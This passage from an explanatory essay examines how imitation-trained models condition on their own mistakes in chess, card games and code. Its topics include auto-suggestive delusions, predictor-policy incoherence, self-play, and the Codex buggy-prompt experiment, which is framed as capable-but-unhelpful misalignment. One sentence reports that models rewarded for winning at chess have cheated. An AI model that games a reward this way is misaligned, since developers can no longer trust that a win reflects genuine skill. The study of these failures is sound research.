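Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each formula. With the first formula, the model settled on a wrong arm in two runs, and in one of those it chose arm 3 on 19 of the 20 pulls. With the second, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs. These runs are only illustrations. The arm 3 run is also more repetitive than it should be under the stated numbers, since even a model certain that arm 3 was best would pull it only 60% of the time.

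The same thing can happen in text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell, as it would if someone who knew the answer had written it, so the model may predict more text consistent with Maxwell being the author.

The effect is negligible when the model's observations already reveal the hidden fact. In chess, both players see the whole board, so an ideal predictor doesn't have to guess about hidden pieces. Card games are more susceptible to the effect because players' hands are hidden. Ortega and colleagues mention an expert who can see the opponents' hands. Such an expert would presumably bet heavily when those hands were poor. A model trained on the bets alone might bet heavily by chance, and then continue as if the opponents had poor cards.

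### When the model samples a blunder

A chess record does hide the players' skill. In the earlier example, weak players blunder on 15% of their moves and strong players on 2%. If the model starts with even odds between them, it gives blunders a probability of 8.5%, and at temperature 1 it plays them that often. If its first move is a blunder, the estimated chance that White is weak rises from 50% to 88%, and the predicted blunder rate for the next move rises to 13.5%, even though the blunder came from a random draw and not from a weak player.

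When the model predicts weak moves for White, it also plays them, so its low estimate of White's skill comes true. By contrast, a prediction about a stock can be proved wrong, because the stock rises or falls whatever the model predicts.

This leaves the model's average blunder rate at 8.5%, because clean first moves, which lower the predicted rate to 8.0%, are far more common than blunders. Over many games, a perfect predictor at temperature 1 reproduces the mixture of players in its training data. In a game of 40 moves, it would make about 0.8 blunders in the half of games where it ends up imitating a strong player and 6 in the other half. If it didn't treat its own moves as evidence of the player's strength, its expected number of blunders would be 3.4 in every game. The model's early random draws help determine which kind of player it imitates for the rest of the game.

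Real models can lose this balance because they also make mistakes they did not predict, for example by misreading where a bishop is. In the example above, a blunder cancels about 14 clean moves, so the skill estimate tends to fall if the model blunders more than about once in 15 moves. A model that imitates strong players but also blunders on 5% of its moves by misreading the board would blunder on about 7% in total, so its skill estimate would gradually fall even if it started high. Researchers have measured that language models make more errors in long tasks after their own earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

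A low temperature biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The model then avoids any blunder that is less probable than the sound move, so its games contain fewer blunders than those of the players it copies.

### The three-cards game

Predictor-policy incoherence is a model's mistake about how well it will act later, unlike auto-suggestive delusions, which are mistakes about the past. Douglas and colleagues demonstrate this incoherence with a game that has no opponent and no hidden information.

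In each of three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence loses. The training data comes from players who pick at random.

A random player who opens with a diamond completes the winning sequence one time in four, while one who opens with a heart wins half the time. Half the players choose each opening, so diamond openings produce wins in 1/8 of all games and heart openings in 1/4. Only a third of winners therefore opened with a diamond, so a perfect predictor prompted for a winning game also opens with a diamond a third of the time.

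Yet once the model had opened with a diamond, it would always play the other two correctly, because every winner who opened with a diamond did so. It wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two-thirds, of its games, when it could win them all by always opening with a diamond. At a temperature near zero, it would always open with a heart and win only half.

To measure the problem, write π(a | s) for the probability that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, takes action a in state s. Asking this policy for a win gives a new policy:

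G(π)(a | s) = p_π(a | s, win)

The incoherence of π is the total difference between the two:

κ(π) = Σₛ D_KL( G(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p. It equals Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a)), which is zero when q and p are identical. So κ reaches zero when asking for a win no longer changes the policy in any state.

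Excluding states from which nobody can win, κ is about 1.44 for the random players. The opening contributes only 0.06 of this. The rest comes from the second and third cards of the diamond sequence, where asking for a win helps. So κ measures how much asking for a win changes the policy, but not how much the incoherence worsens play.

### Retraining on the model's own games

The model can correct its opening by playing many games itself and then training on the ones it won. The table follows from the rules of the game, assuming each model learns perfectly from unlimited games.

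| Player | Odds of opening with a diamond rather than a heart | Games won | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% | 1.44 |
| Model asked for a win | 1:2 | 66.7% | 0.06 |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75.0% | 0.06 |
| After two | 2:1 | 83.3% | 0.04 |
| After three | 4:1 | 90.0% | 0.03 |

Asking the model for a win the first time makes its opening worse, because random players won half as often with the diamond as with the heart. But it also corrects the model's second and third cards. In the model's own games, the diamond opening always wins and the heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model opens with the diamond.

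Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to optimal play under certain assumptions. The game must have a fixed starting state, a limited length, and a finite number of states and actions. The policy may depend only on the current state, and must initially give every action a nonzero probability in every state. The only reward comes at the end of the game, for either a win or no win. They also assume that each retraining is exact, as in the table.

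The proof works backwards from the last action. Each retraining multiplies an action's probability by its win rate, so after k rounds:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × p(win | a)ᵏ

Any action with less than the best win rate gradually disappears. Once the last action is correct, the win rates for the action before it reflect correct play, and so on back to the opening.

The assumption about rewards fails in chess because games can end in a draw. The earlier example compared a gamble that wins 30% of the time with a quiet move that wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws. The quiet move scores more points, but ten rounds of keeping only the wins would turn even odds between the two moves into about 58 to 1 for the gamble.

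The theorem also assumes that the environment, including any opponent, stays the same. If the model keeps playing people who fall for a trap, retraining will teach it to set the trap every time. So retraining corrects the model's expectations about its own later moves, but it corrects the assumption of a weak opponent only if the new games are against stronger opponents.

Retraining can also remove auto-suggestive delusions if the results come from the real environment. Suppose developers record the trading model's purchases with the profits and losses that actually followed. Half of these purchases lose money, so the next model learns that its decision to buy is not evidence that the stock will make money. Ortega and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a language model's output is added to a text collection and the model trains on it again. If the trading model generated the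 profits as well as the purchases, every purchase in the new data would bring a profit, and retraining would reinforce the error.

The proposed remedy needs an expert who knows the hidden fact. During training, the model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Old recordings can't provide these corrections in general, because once the model acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer matches the model's situation.

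### Retraining in a padlock game and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both repairs on small transformers. For auto-suggestive delusions, they used a padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits were the same in every game and the last five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten digits from them. After flipping some of the last five switches, the model predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts.

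Retraining the model on its own games, labelled with the real results, reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would have a divergence of 1.39.

Retraining hardly changed the model's play. It opened the lock in 16.3% of games before and 17.1% after. If it flips each of the five unknown switches at most once, it tries at most 6 of their 32 possible settings, so it would succeed at most 19% of the time. To do much better, it would have to keep trying settings, which the experts never needed to do. The experts' games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

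In a test of predictor-policy incoherence, researchers trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. They retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it moved first. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Model asked for a win | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
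|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Without the request for a win, the original model scored 0.57 moving first and 0.33 moving second, so the request helped even before retraining. Retraining improved the scores further, but measured incoherence fell and then rose again. When the model moved first, incoherence ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it makes the better play hard to attribute to reduced incoherence. The model may simply have benefited from practice against the same random opponent. A perfect player moving first would score close to 1 against such an opponent, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

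### Why long plans suffer most

In chess, the three-cards argument counts against any plan that needs several good moves in a row. The sacrifice in the earlier example needs five accurate moves. If the players in the data find each one 70% of the time, they win with it in 0.7⁵, or 17%, of games. If equally many players choose a quiet line that wins half the time, the sacrifice accounts for only 25% of the wins. If the plan needs ten accurate moves, its share is 5%, so a model asked for a win will rarely start it.

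Tic-tac-toe games are too short to show much of this. In chess, the model's caution may also be partly justified, because a player who misses the best move can still win if the opponent errs too. Winning games therefore don't always contain the best move, as they do in the diamond sequence, where a wrong card always loses. If White still wins 40% of the time after missing the last move of the plan, asking for a win raises the model's chance of finding that move only from 70% to 85%.

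Describing the player as strong helps, because strong players finish more of the plans they start. If masters find each move 98% of the time, the sacrifice that needs five moves wins 90% of the games in which they try it, and its share of the wins rises to 64%. The model then starts the plan more often because the players it copies can carry it out.

### Drifting into unfamiliar positions

Imitation can also fail because small errors take the model into situations its demonstrators never faced. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) examines this problem, known as compounding error, in two video games. In a racing game, a program learned to steer a kart by copying a human driver. The driver's laps were very similar and showed the program little about how to recover from a mistake, so it kept falling off the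 track however many laps it learned from. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The program copying it never saw a jump from right next to an obstacle, and it often got stuck there.

If a program imitating an expert errs with probability ε in situations the expert met, its loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, whereas independent errors that did no lasting harm would add Tε. Ross and colleagues cite a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own outputs, it averages 6.4 errors in a sequence of 40 instead of 0.4.

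Their solution, DAgger, lets the program act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches. The program then trains on all the answers collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The benefit depends on whether an expert could recover from the program's mistakes. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger avoids the squared growth when such recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, asking the expert during training gives no improvement over plain copying.

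Compounding error starts with a prediction error, so it disappears when ε = 0. Auto-suggestive delusions and predictor-policy incoherence remain even if the model predicts its training data perfectly. More data of the same kind, or a larger model, can therefore reduce compounding error but won't fix the other two problems.

When a chess model makes a bad move and then keeps playing badly, it may have lowered its skill estimate, or it may have drifted into positions unlike those in its training data. These can look the same from outside, but the training data and the bad moves offer clues. Games on Lichess are full of blunders, so one ordinary blunder leaves a model trained on them in a fairly familiar position, and a lower skill estimate is the more natural explanation. Drift is more plausible for a model trained only on stronger players' games, or after a series of random moves. If the model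 has lowered its skill estimate, its mistakes should be typical of weak players, and Maia-2 at a low rating should predict them fairly well. If it has drifted, it may play moves that hardly any person would choose.

### Measuring whether a model's predictions fit together

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar et al., 2026) gives a general test for a related mismatch. A model is coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its predictions after each possible new observation, weighted by the probability it gives that observation. The ideal chess predictor passes, because its predicted blunder rate of 8.5% is the weighted average of 13.5% after a blunder and 8.0% after a clean move. The paper's incoherence ratio is the squared gap between the current prediction and that average, divided by the spread of the updated predictions, so a coherent model scores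 zero.

In one experiment, Reason and colleagues had eight kinds of approximate model choose which data to collect next. Two formulas that always agree for a coherent model disagreed in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. More frequent disagreement meant that incoherence distorted the model's choices more, but how much a changed choice hurt the results depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

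This test would not detect predictor-policy incoherence. The ideal model in the three-cards game updates its predictions perfectly, so its ratio is zero, yet it opens with the wrong card two times out of three. The experiments also cover only decisions with a single update, not longer sequences of actions.

The test could still help explain why a language model gets worse after its own blunders. Researchers could estimate the chance that White blunders on move 20, let the model sample move 10 at temperature 1, and estimate the chance again. Over many samples, an ideal predictor of human games would give a second estimate that equals the first on average. If a language model's second estimate were higher on average, some of its decline would come from a flaw in how it updates.

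## How training to win differs from training to copy

The two training goals can favour different moves in the same position. In the earlier example, White can take a pawn but loses a piece for it. Of the players in the records, 60% took the pawn and 40% found the right move. Suppose also that White averages 0.25 points per game after taking the pawn and 0.55 after the right move.

Write p(a) for the share of players who chose move a, Q(a) for the average score after it, and π(a) for the probability that the model gives it. For this position, an imitation objective maximises

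Σₐ p(a) log π(a)

while training to win maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a)

The first sum is largest when π equals p, so the model takes the pawn 60% of the time, whatever the scores. The second sum is largest when the model always plays the move with the highest score, however rare it is in the records. That score, Q, depends on how the opponent replies and how the model plays afterwards, so anyone who trains a model to win also has to choose an opponent.

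| How the model chooses | Right move played | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the players at temperature 1 | 40% | 0.37 |
| Copies the players at a temperature near zero | 0% | 0.25 |
| The same, if the 60% had made six different mistakes equally often | 100% | 0.55 |
| Is trained to win | 100% | 0.55 |

In the third row, each mistake is as bad as taking the pawn, but people choose each one only 10% of the time, so the right move is the most common choice. If people's mistakes are spread across enough different moves, a copying model can therefore match one trained to win, even without learning any game results.

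### How far copying can go

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. They call the people in the data experts, however weakly they play. Their theory assumes that all experts face the same range of positions, that each is equally likely to supply the move in any position, and that the model learns perfectly from unlimited data. The model's predictions f̄ are then the average of the predictions for the k experts, and its average reward R is the average of theirs:

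R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

At temperature 1, the model can therefore never beat the best expert. At a low temperature it sometimes can, because it plays the most common move, as if the experts had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always playing the most common move.

Two cases meet this condition. In one, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. In the other, each expert plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest, and the test includes positions from at least two experts' areas.

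For example, suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of positions and otherwise pick randomly from 30 legal moves. In every position, the best move gets 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/30, or 13%, of the choices, and every other move gets 3%. Each player finds the best move 13% of the time, but a model that has learned these frequencies always finds it at near-zero temperature, because it picks the most common move.

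Shared mistakes can easily spoil this result. If the nine players who don't know the best move each choose the same wrong move 15% of the time, that move gets 13.5% of the choices and the best move only 12.6%, so the model makes the mistake every time.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. Each model learned only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 in Glicko-2, Lichess's rating system. The training text included the moves and the result but no ratings.

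At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the rating for the 1000-capped model is given as about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 0.93 points per game against one rated 1000. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The ratings come from 300 games per model against three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had rated those levels by playing them against Maia models on Lichess. The margin of error for the lowest level in that test was about 45 points, far less than the first model's gain.

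In an analysis of 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against this level, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Low temperature thus seems to help most at a few critical moments, where a typical player might blunder but most players wouldn't make the same blunder.

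### The model that did not exceed its cap

The model trained on games below 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data contained too little variety for a vote to help. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found the least variety in the games below 1500 and the most in those below 1000. In their view, a 1000-rated player is a noisy version of a 1500-rated one, but the same relation does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

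The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only once in the data. A simpler explanation is that 1500 may be roughly the limit for a network of this size with this training, since two models with different caps ended up around that level and the third did not get past it.

Karvonen's larger model is the same size and gives some support to this. Its win rate against Stockfish's lowest level implies a rating of about 1440, well below the average of its training games. But the two rating scales may not match exactly, and size alone can't set the limit, since further training on grandmasters' games made copies of his model stronger.

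The Maia models, which copy players of a given strength, show a similar pattern. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reports that the weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they copy when run at a low temperature. But the models improve much less from one level to the next than the players do. The strongest model, which copies players rated 1900 to 1999, is rated hundreds of points below them.

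The exception is bullet chess, where players have very little time to think. This suggests that the model can copy quick judgments but not the calculation that strong players do when they have time. Choosing the most common move filters out a blunder that only one player makes. But a good move that each player found by looking five moves ahead is harder to copy, because the game record leaves out the calculation and the network has to produce the move in a single pass.

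### Choosing whom to copy

The theory behind the chess experiment assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people in its training data. It can cancel out their independent errors, follow the people who know most about the topic, or combine facts when no single person knew all of them.

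The experiments used invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the language model, GPT-2, could not have learned them beforehand. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on short paragraphs generated from each simulated expert's version of the facts. To test whether errors cancel out, they gave each expert a random selection of correct facts and replaced the rest with random errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

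Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote may not help. The model can still do well if people mostly write about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both at temperature 1 only if

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

Here r_a(x) is expert a's score on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a question like x came from a's writing. The condition requires that the expert who is better at a question also tends to be the one who answers it. The model beats both experts only under a stricter condition, that the left-hand side is larger than the gap between their average scores.

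In the experiments, models reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. The experiments also included questions that required two facts known to different experts, to test whether a model could combine knowledge.

The weight g(a | x) plays the same role as the skill estimate in chess. A legal question looks like something a lawyer would answer, so a predictor gives more weight to what lawyers wrote, just as it gives more weight to beginners' moves after a series of blunders. Imitating the likely author helps when the best-qualified people tend to write on the subject, and hurts when earlier blunders make the likely author a weak player.

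### Learning from self-play

A program trained to win can find moves that nobody in the data played. The clearest comparison with copying comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

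Its neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to decide which moves deserve attention and how good the resulting positions are. This search usually picks better moves than the network would on its own. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

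(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game, v is the result the network expected, π(a) is how often the search tried each move, and p(a) is the network's own probability for it.

The second term is the same kind of penalty that a next-token predictor receives, so the network still learns by copying. But it copies the choices made by its own search, which are better than those it would make without searching, and the results of the games correct its estimates of who will win. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. This process uses no human moves, so it isn't limited by them.

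Silver and colleagues trained one network on human games from an online Go server and another of the same design through self-play. They then tested how often each network's most probable move matched a professional player's. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the time. The self-play network matched 49.0% of the time after three days of training, and a larger version reached 51.3% after 40 days.

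The self-play program was worse at predicting professionals' moves than the program with the human-trained network, but it beat that program within 24 hours of starting to learn. Still, the goals of winning and copying overlap a great deal, since a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time.

The human-trained network learned from amateurs, so 54.3% may understate how well a network trained to copy can predict professionals' moves. Jacob and colleagues reached 57.8% with a network trained on professional games, although they tested it on a different collection.

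It is less clear which network better predicts who wins a game between people. According to the text of the Go paper, the human-trained network does, but the paper's table shows that network with the larger error on professional games, 0.207 against 0.177.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead while it played. The full program had a rating of 5,185, while its network alone, always playing its most probable move, had 3,055. A language model that immediately writes down a move resembles the network alone. This difference doesn't affect the comparison with human data, because the program with the human-trained network also used search.

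### Copying the best move or learning what moves are worth

The two Go networks learned from different games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) instead compared three training targets on the same chess positions, taken from Lichess games and scored by Stockfish 16. One model learned to copy Stockfish's best move in each position. A second learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, and a third learned to predict the chance of winning from a given position. The second and third models played the move that they predicted would give them the best chance of winning.

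The models had 9 million parameters and learned from positions in one million games. The table sets the copying model's rating at zero.

| What the model learned | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same number of games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| The value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

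A position has about 30 legal moves, so the model that learned the value of each move had about 30 times as many examples from the same games. When the models trained on equal numbers of examples, it was no longer stronger than the model that learned the value of the position, but both still led the copying model by about 250 Elo points. The Elo formula gives the stronger side an expected score of about 0.81 per game at that gap.

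The copying model learned from a nearly perfect player, so human error can't explain the gap. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that much of the gap arises because the model learned only which move was best. That label doesn't distinguish a second-best move that wins almost as easily from one that loses the queen. Chess records have the same limitation, and the recorded move is often not the best.

The comparison slightly favours the models that learned values, because they evaluate every legal move before choosing, while the copying model chooses in one pass. It also doesn't test training to win directly, because none of these models received a reward for its own games, and the values came from an engine that already played extremely well.

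Those values estimate the result if strong play follows, but the model, which is weaker than Stockfish, has to play the later moves. In overwhelmingly won positions, the model rated several moves as certain to win, kept switching between plans, and sometimes drew or lost. The researchers had to add a rule that let Stockfish choose among the model's top moves in such positions. The problem is almost the reverse of the one in the three-cards game, where the model underestimated how well it would play later.

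### Which opponent each method assumes

A model that copies people plays moves meant for the opponents those people faced. A program trained by self-play faces a copy of itself instead. A trap may work at first because neither side has learned the refutation, and training then makes the program play it more often. But the losing side also learns, and once it finds the refutation, the trap starts to lose games and training makes it less likely.

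Self-play is safe against every opponent only if it reaches perfect play. A program that falls short has practised mainly against moves like its own, and it may misjudge positions that only a very different opponent would create. Attacks on superhuman Go programs have shown this weakness by leading them into positions they badly misjudged. Self-play replaces the assumption that the opponent is a weak human with the assumption that the opponent plays much like the program.

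The choice of opponent also affects how strong a program appears. The largest model that Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 270 million parameters, earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that people resign losing positions that the model might have failed to win, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The ratings may also not be comparable, because most people on Lichess rarely play programs.

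Assuming perfect replies is a disadvantage when the opponent is a person. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so a program that judges moves only by that standard rates them all the same, even if one would be harder for a person to answer. A human player would set a trap there, and a model that copies people might do the same.

Practising only against copies of itself hurts a system more when players have to cooperate. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. If the car had practised only with copies of itself, they might all have settled on a rule for who goes first that human drivers don't follow. In that case, a car trained to copy people would better predict what the other drivers will do.

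### Search that stays close to human play

Training or search can also combine the two goals. One way is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for departing from what people do:

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ D_KL(π ‖ p)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and D_KL is the measure of distance between two distributions introduced with the three-cards game. The best answer has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

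In the position with the pawn, a λ of 1 raises the right move's probability only from 40% to 47%. At 0.3 it reaches 64%, and at 0.1 it reaches 93%. The moves people make still affect the model's choice, but as λ falls, the right move's better score increasingly outweighs people's preference.

Jacob and colleagues ran a search like AlphaGo Zero's, starting from the Maia chess models. A setting controls how strongly the search favours the moves people are likely to make. With a well-chosen setting and 50 simulated continuations per move, the search predicted human moves better than the Maia models alone at every level they tested. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated about 1900. In Go, where they started from a network trained on professional games, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

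The search also made the models much stronger. With some search settings, a model won more than 90% of its games against the same model without search, and it still predicted people's moves better. The researchers did not play these models against people, so they couldn't measure how closely the models now matched the strength of the players they copied.

Search helped most with stronger players, and the best setting for them relied more on expected scores and less on the model's first guess. This fits the earlier evidence that copying misses strong players' calculation. The result also means that training a model to win doesn't always make it less like a person. People are also trying to win, and a little search recovers some of the thinking that their recorded moves leave out.

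The method also falls between copying and training to win in how it treats the opponent. The search starts from replies that a person might play, then favors those that score well for the opponent. But its estimates of who is winning come from games between people of a certain strength, so it may still rely on some of those players' mistakes, although less than a model that copies them directly.

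### How reasoning models play chess

In a benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, chat and reasoning models available in 2025 each played 30 games as Black against a program that moved at random. Before each move, a model could ask for the current board or a list of legal moves. It lost the game if it failed too many times to produce a valid command.

| Average over the models | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
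|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid commands | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The models without reasoning training did terribly, though the random player seldom outplayed them. Most of their games ended because they gave invalid commands. Other games ran long. One version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, most of which must have lasted close to the limit of 100 moves per side. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 at its medium reasoning setting, won every game.

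These results therefore mix chess skill with the ability to follow instructions. Scores for individual moves separate the two better because they count only valid moves. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, whereas Jiao and colleagues used a threshold of 10 points. GPT-4.1-mini, a model without reasoning training, blundered on 31.3% of its valid moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low setting and 4.2% at medium.

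The models could ask for the board, so losing track of the pieces over a long list of moves can't explain their blunders, but they could still misread the board they received. When the researchers replaced the default diagram with FEN, a compact text code for a position, the score of o4-mini on its low setting rose from 73.3% to 95.0%, counting a draw as half a win. The change made almost no difference for Grok 3 Mini. Trouble with the format seems to cause some of the weak play, at least in some models.

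The researchers also ran another variation that bears directly on whether a record of bad moves makes a reasoning model play badly. In these games, the model received the earlier moves, which the standard set-up leaves out. Because the opponent moved at random, many of those moves were terrible.

| Model and set-up | Without earlier moves | With earlier moves |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini (low), standard | 61.7% | 75.0% |
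| Grok 3 Mini (low), board and legal moves supplied | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| o4-mini (low), standard | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini (low), board and legal moves supplied | 96.7% | 95.0% |

The scores rose twice and fell twice, and with 30 games each, chance could easily produce differences of this size. There is no sign that the record greatly weakened either model. But moderately worse moves might not affect the scores noticeably, as with Acher's games against a random mover, and the opponent's moves did not look like a beginner's.

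Against an adjustable chess engine, o3 at its low setting reached a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average player on chess.com. Ruoss and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in 2023, at 1755 in games mostly against other programs on Lichess. The two tests used different rating scales and set-ups, and the first counted technical failures such as timeouts against the model. But the difference in rating scales alone probably can't explain a gap of almost 1,000 points.

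The older model continued game records, and its training text seems to have contained many good examples of these. The reasoning models' extra training rewarded correct answers to other kinds of problems rather than wins at chess. The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may play much better.

A developer could reward a language model for winning chess games, which would make its training more like AlphaGo Zero's. If its opponent moved at random, the model would learn that almost any attack succeeds. Playing stronger opponents would force it to learn which attacks are sound. The developer would also need to avoid rewarding wins obtained by cheating, because rewarding models for winning has led some to cheat at chess.

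## The same effect in code and in long tasks

Programmers differ in how often they write bugs, and a file that already contains several bugs will probably contain more. A model trained to continue code should therefore write worse code after buggy code, much as a chess model predicts worse moves after blunders. Code also avoids one difficulty of the chess experiments, which is that strange opening moves make the board harder to follow. A bug in one function need not make the next function harder to write.

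### Buggy examples before a new problem

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, a next-token predictor that OpenAI had trained further on Python files shared on GitHub. They measured its ability with HumanEval, a set of hand-written problems that each describe what a function should do. The model writes the function, and automated tests check it. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt.

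For the experiment with bugs, the researchers wrote one subtly wrong solution to each of 30 of the problems. One was meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a one-letter slip made it sort the letters of the whole sentence. Another was meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it listed none if the first was farther from the Sun than the second.

Some prompts contained three problems with correct solutions, followed by a new problem. Others had the same format, but all three solutions had bugs. A third kind contained only the new problem. The researchers ran the models on 158 problems at a temperature of 0.2, and never included the problem being tested among the examples.

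Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but didn't close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. This is consistent with Codex defaulting to the average quality of code on GitHub, but correct examples could also help by showing what a full solution looks like.

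Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, presumed that the gap grew because larger models are better at learning that buggy code follows buggy code. But a gap in pass rates can also grow because larger models solve more problems to begin with. On the standard test, the Codex model with 300 million parameters solved only 13.2% of problems. If buggy examples made every model lose the same share of its correct solutions, say a quarter, the gap would be about 3 percentage points for that model and 7 for the largest.

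Buggy examples might instead confuse the model because they are unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose a common kind of bug. One of the three buggy solutions they print lacks a required "else" and wouldn't run, so not all the bugs were subtle. Still, these examples are much closer to ordinary human mistakes than 20 random chess moves are.

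### When a model that could do better counts as misaligned

The researchers used the experiment to illustrate a distinction between a model that can't do what the user wants and one that can but doesn't. They call a model misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, and it meets two conditions:

1. It is capable of giving the preferred output.
2. It is capable of telling when the user wants that output and when the user wants the other.

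"Capable" here includes abilities that only appear after a better prompt, a small amount of further training or a change to the model's internals. By this standard, Karvonen's chess models were capable of better play after a random opening, because adding the skill vector produced it.

Codex meets the first condition, because it wrote better code after correct examples. The evidence for the second is weaker. The researchers assume that a little further training would teach the model to detect when a prompt asks for correct code, but they don't report trying it. Codex's small improvement after such an instruction suggests that it could already make some use of it.

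A reader of the newsletter objected that a predictor isn't misaligned when it continues buggy code with buggy code, because it was trained to do that. Shah replied that he cares whether the model solves his problem, whatever it was trained to do. He pointed out that people also call a system misaligned when it exploits a badly designed reward, although it too is doing what its training rewarded. The two expected much the same behaviour from Codex and disagreed mostly about the word "misaligned". The test doesn't require the model to have intentions.

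### Code that people got wrong before

Later studies gave models real code up to the point where a programmer had once made a mistake. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects, typically a wrong variable name or a call to the wrong method. They checked whether each completion matched the original bug, the later fix or neither. Codex and two other families of code model avoided some of the bugs, but reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix.

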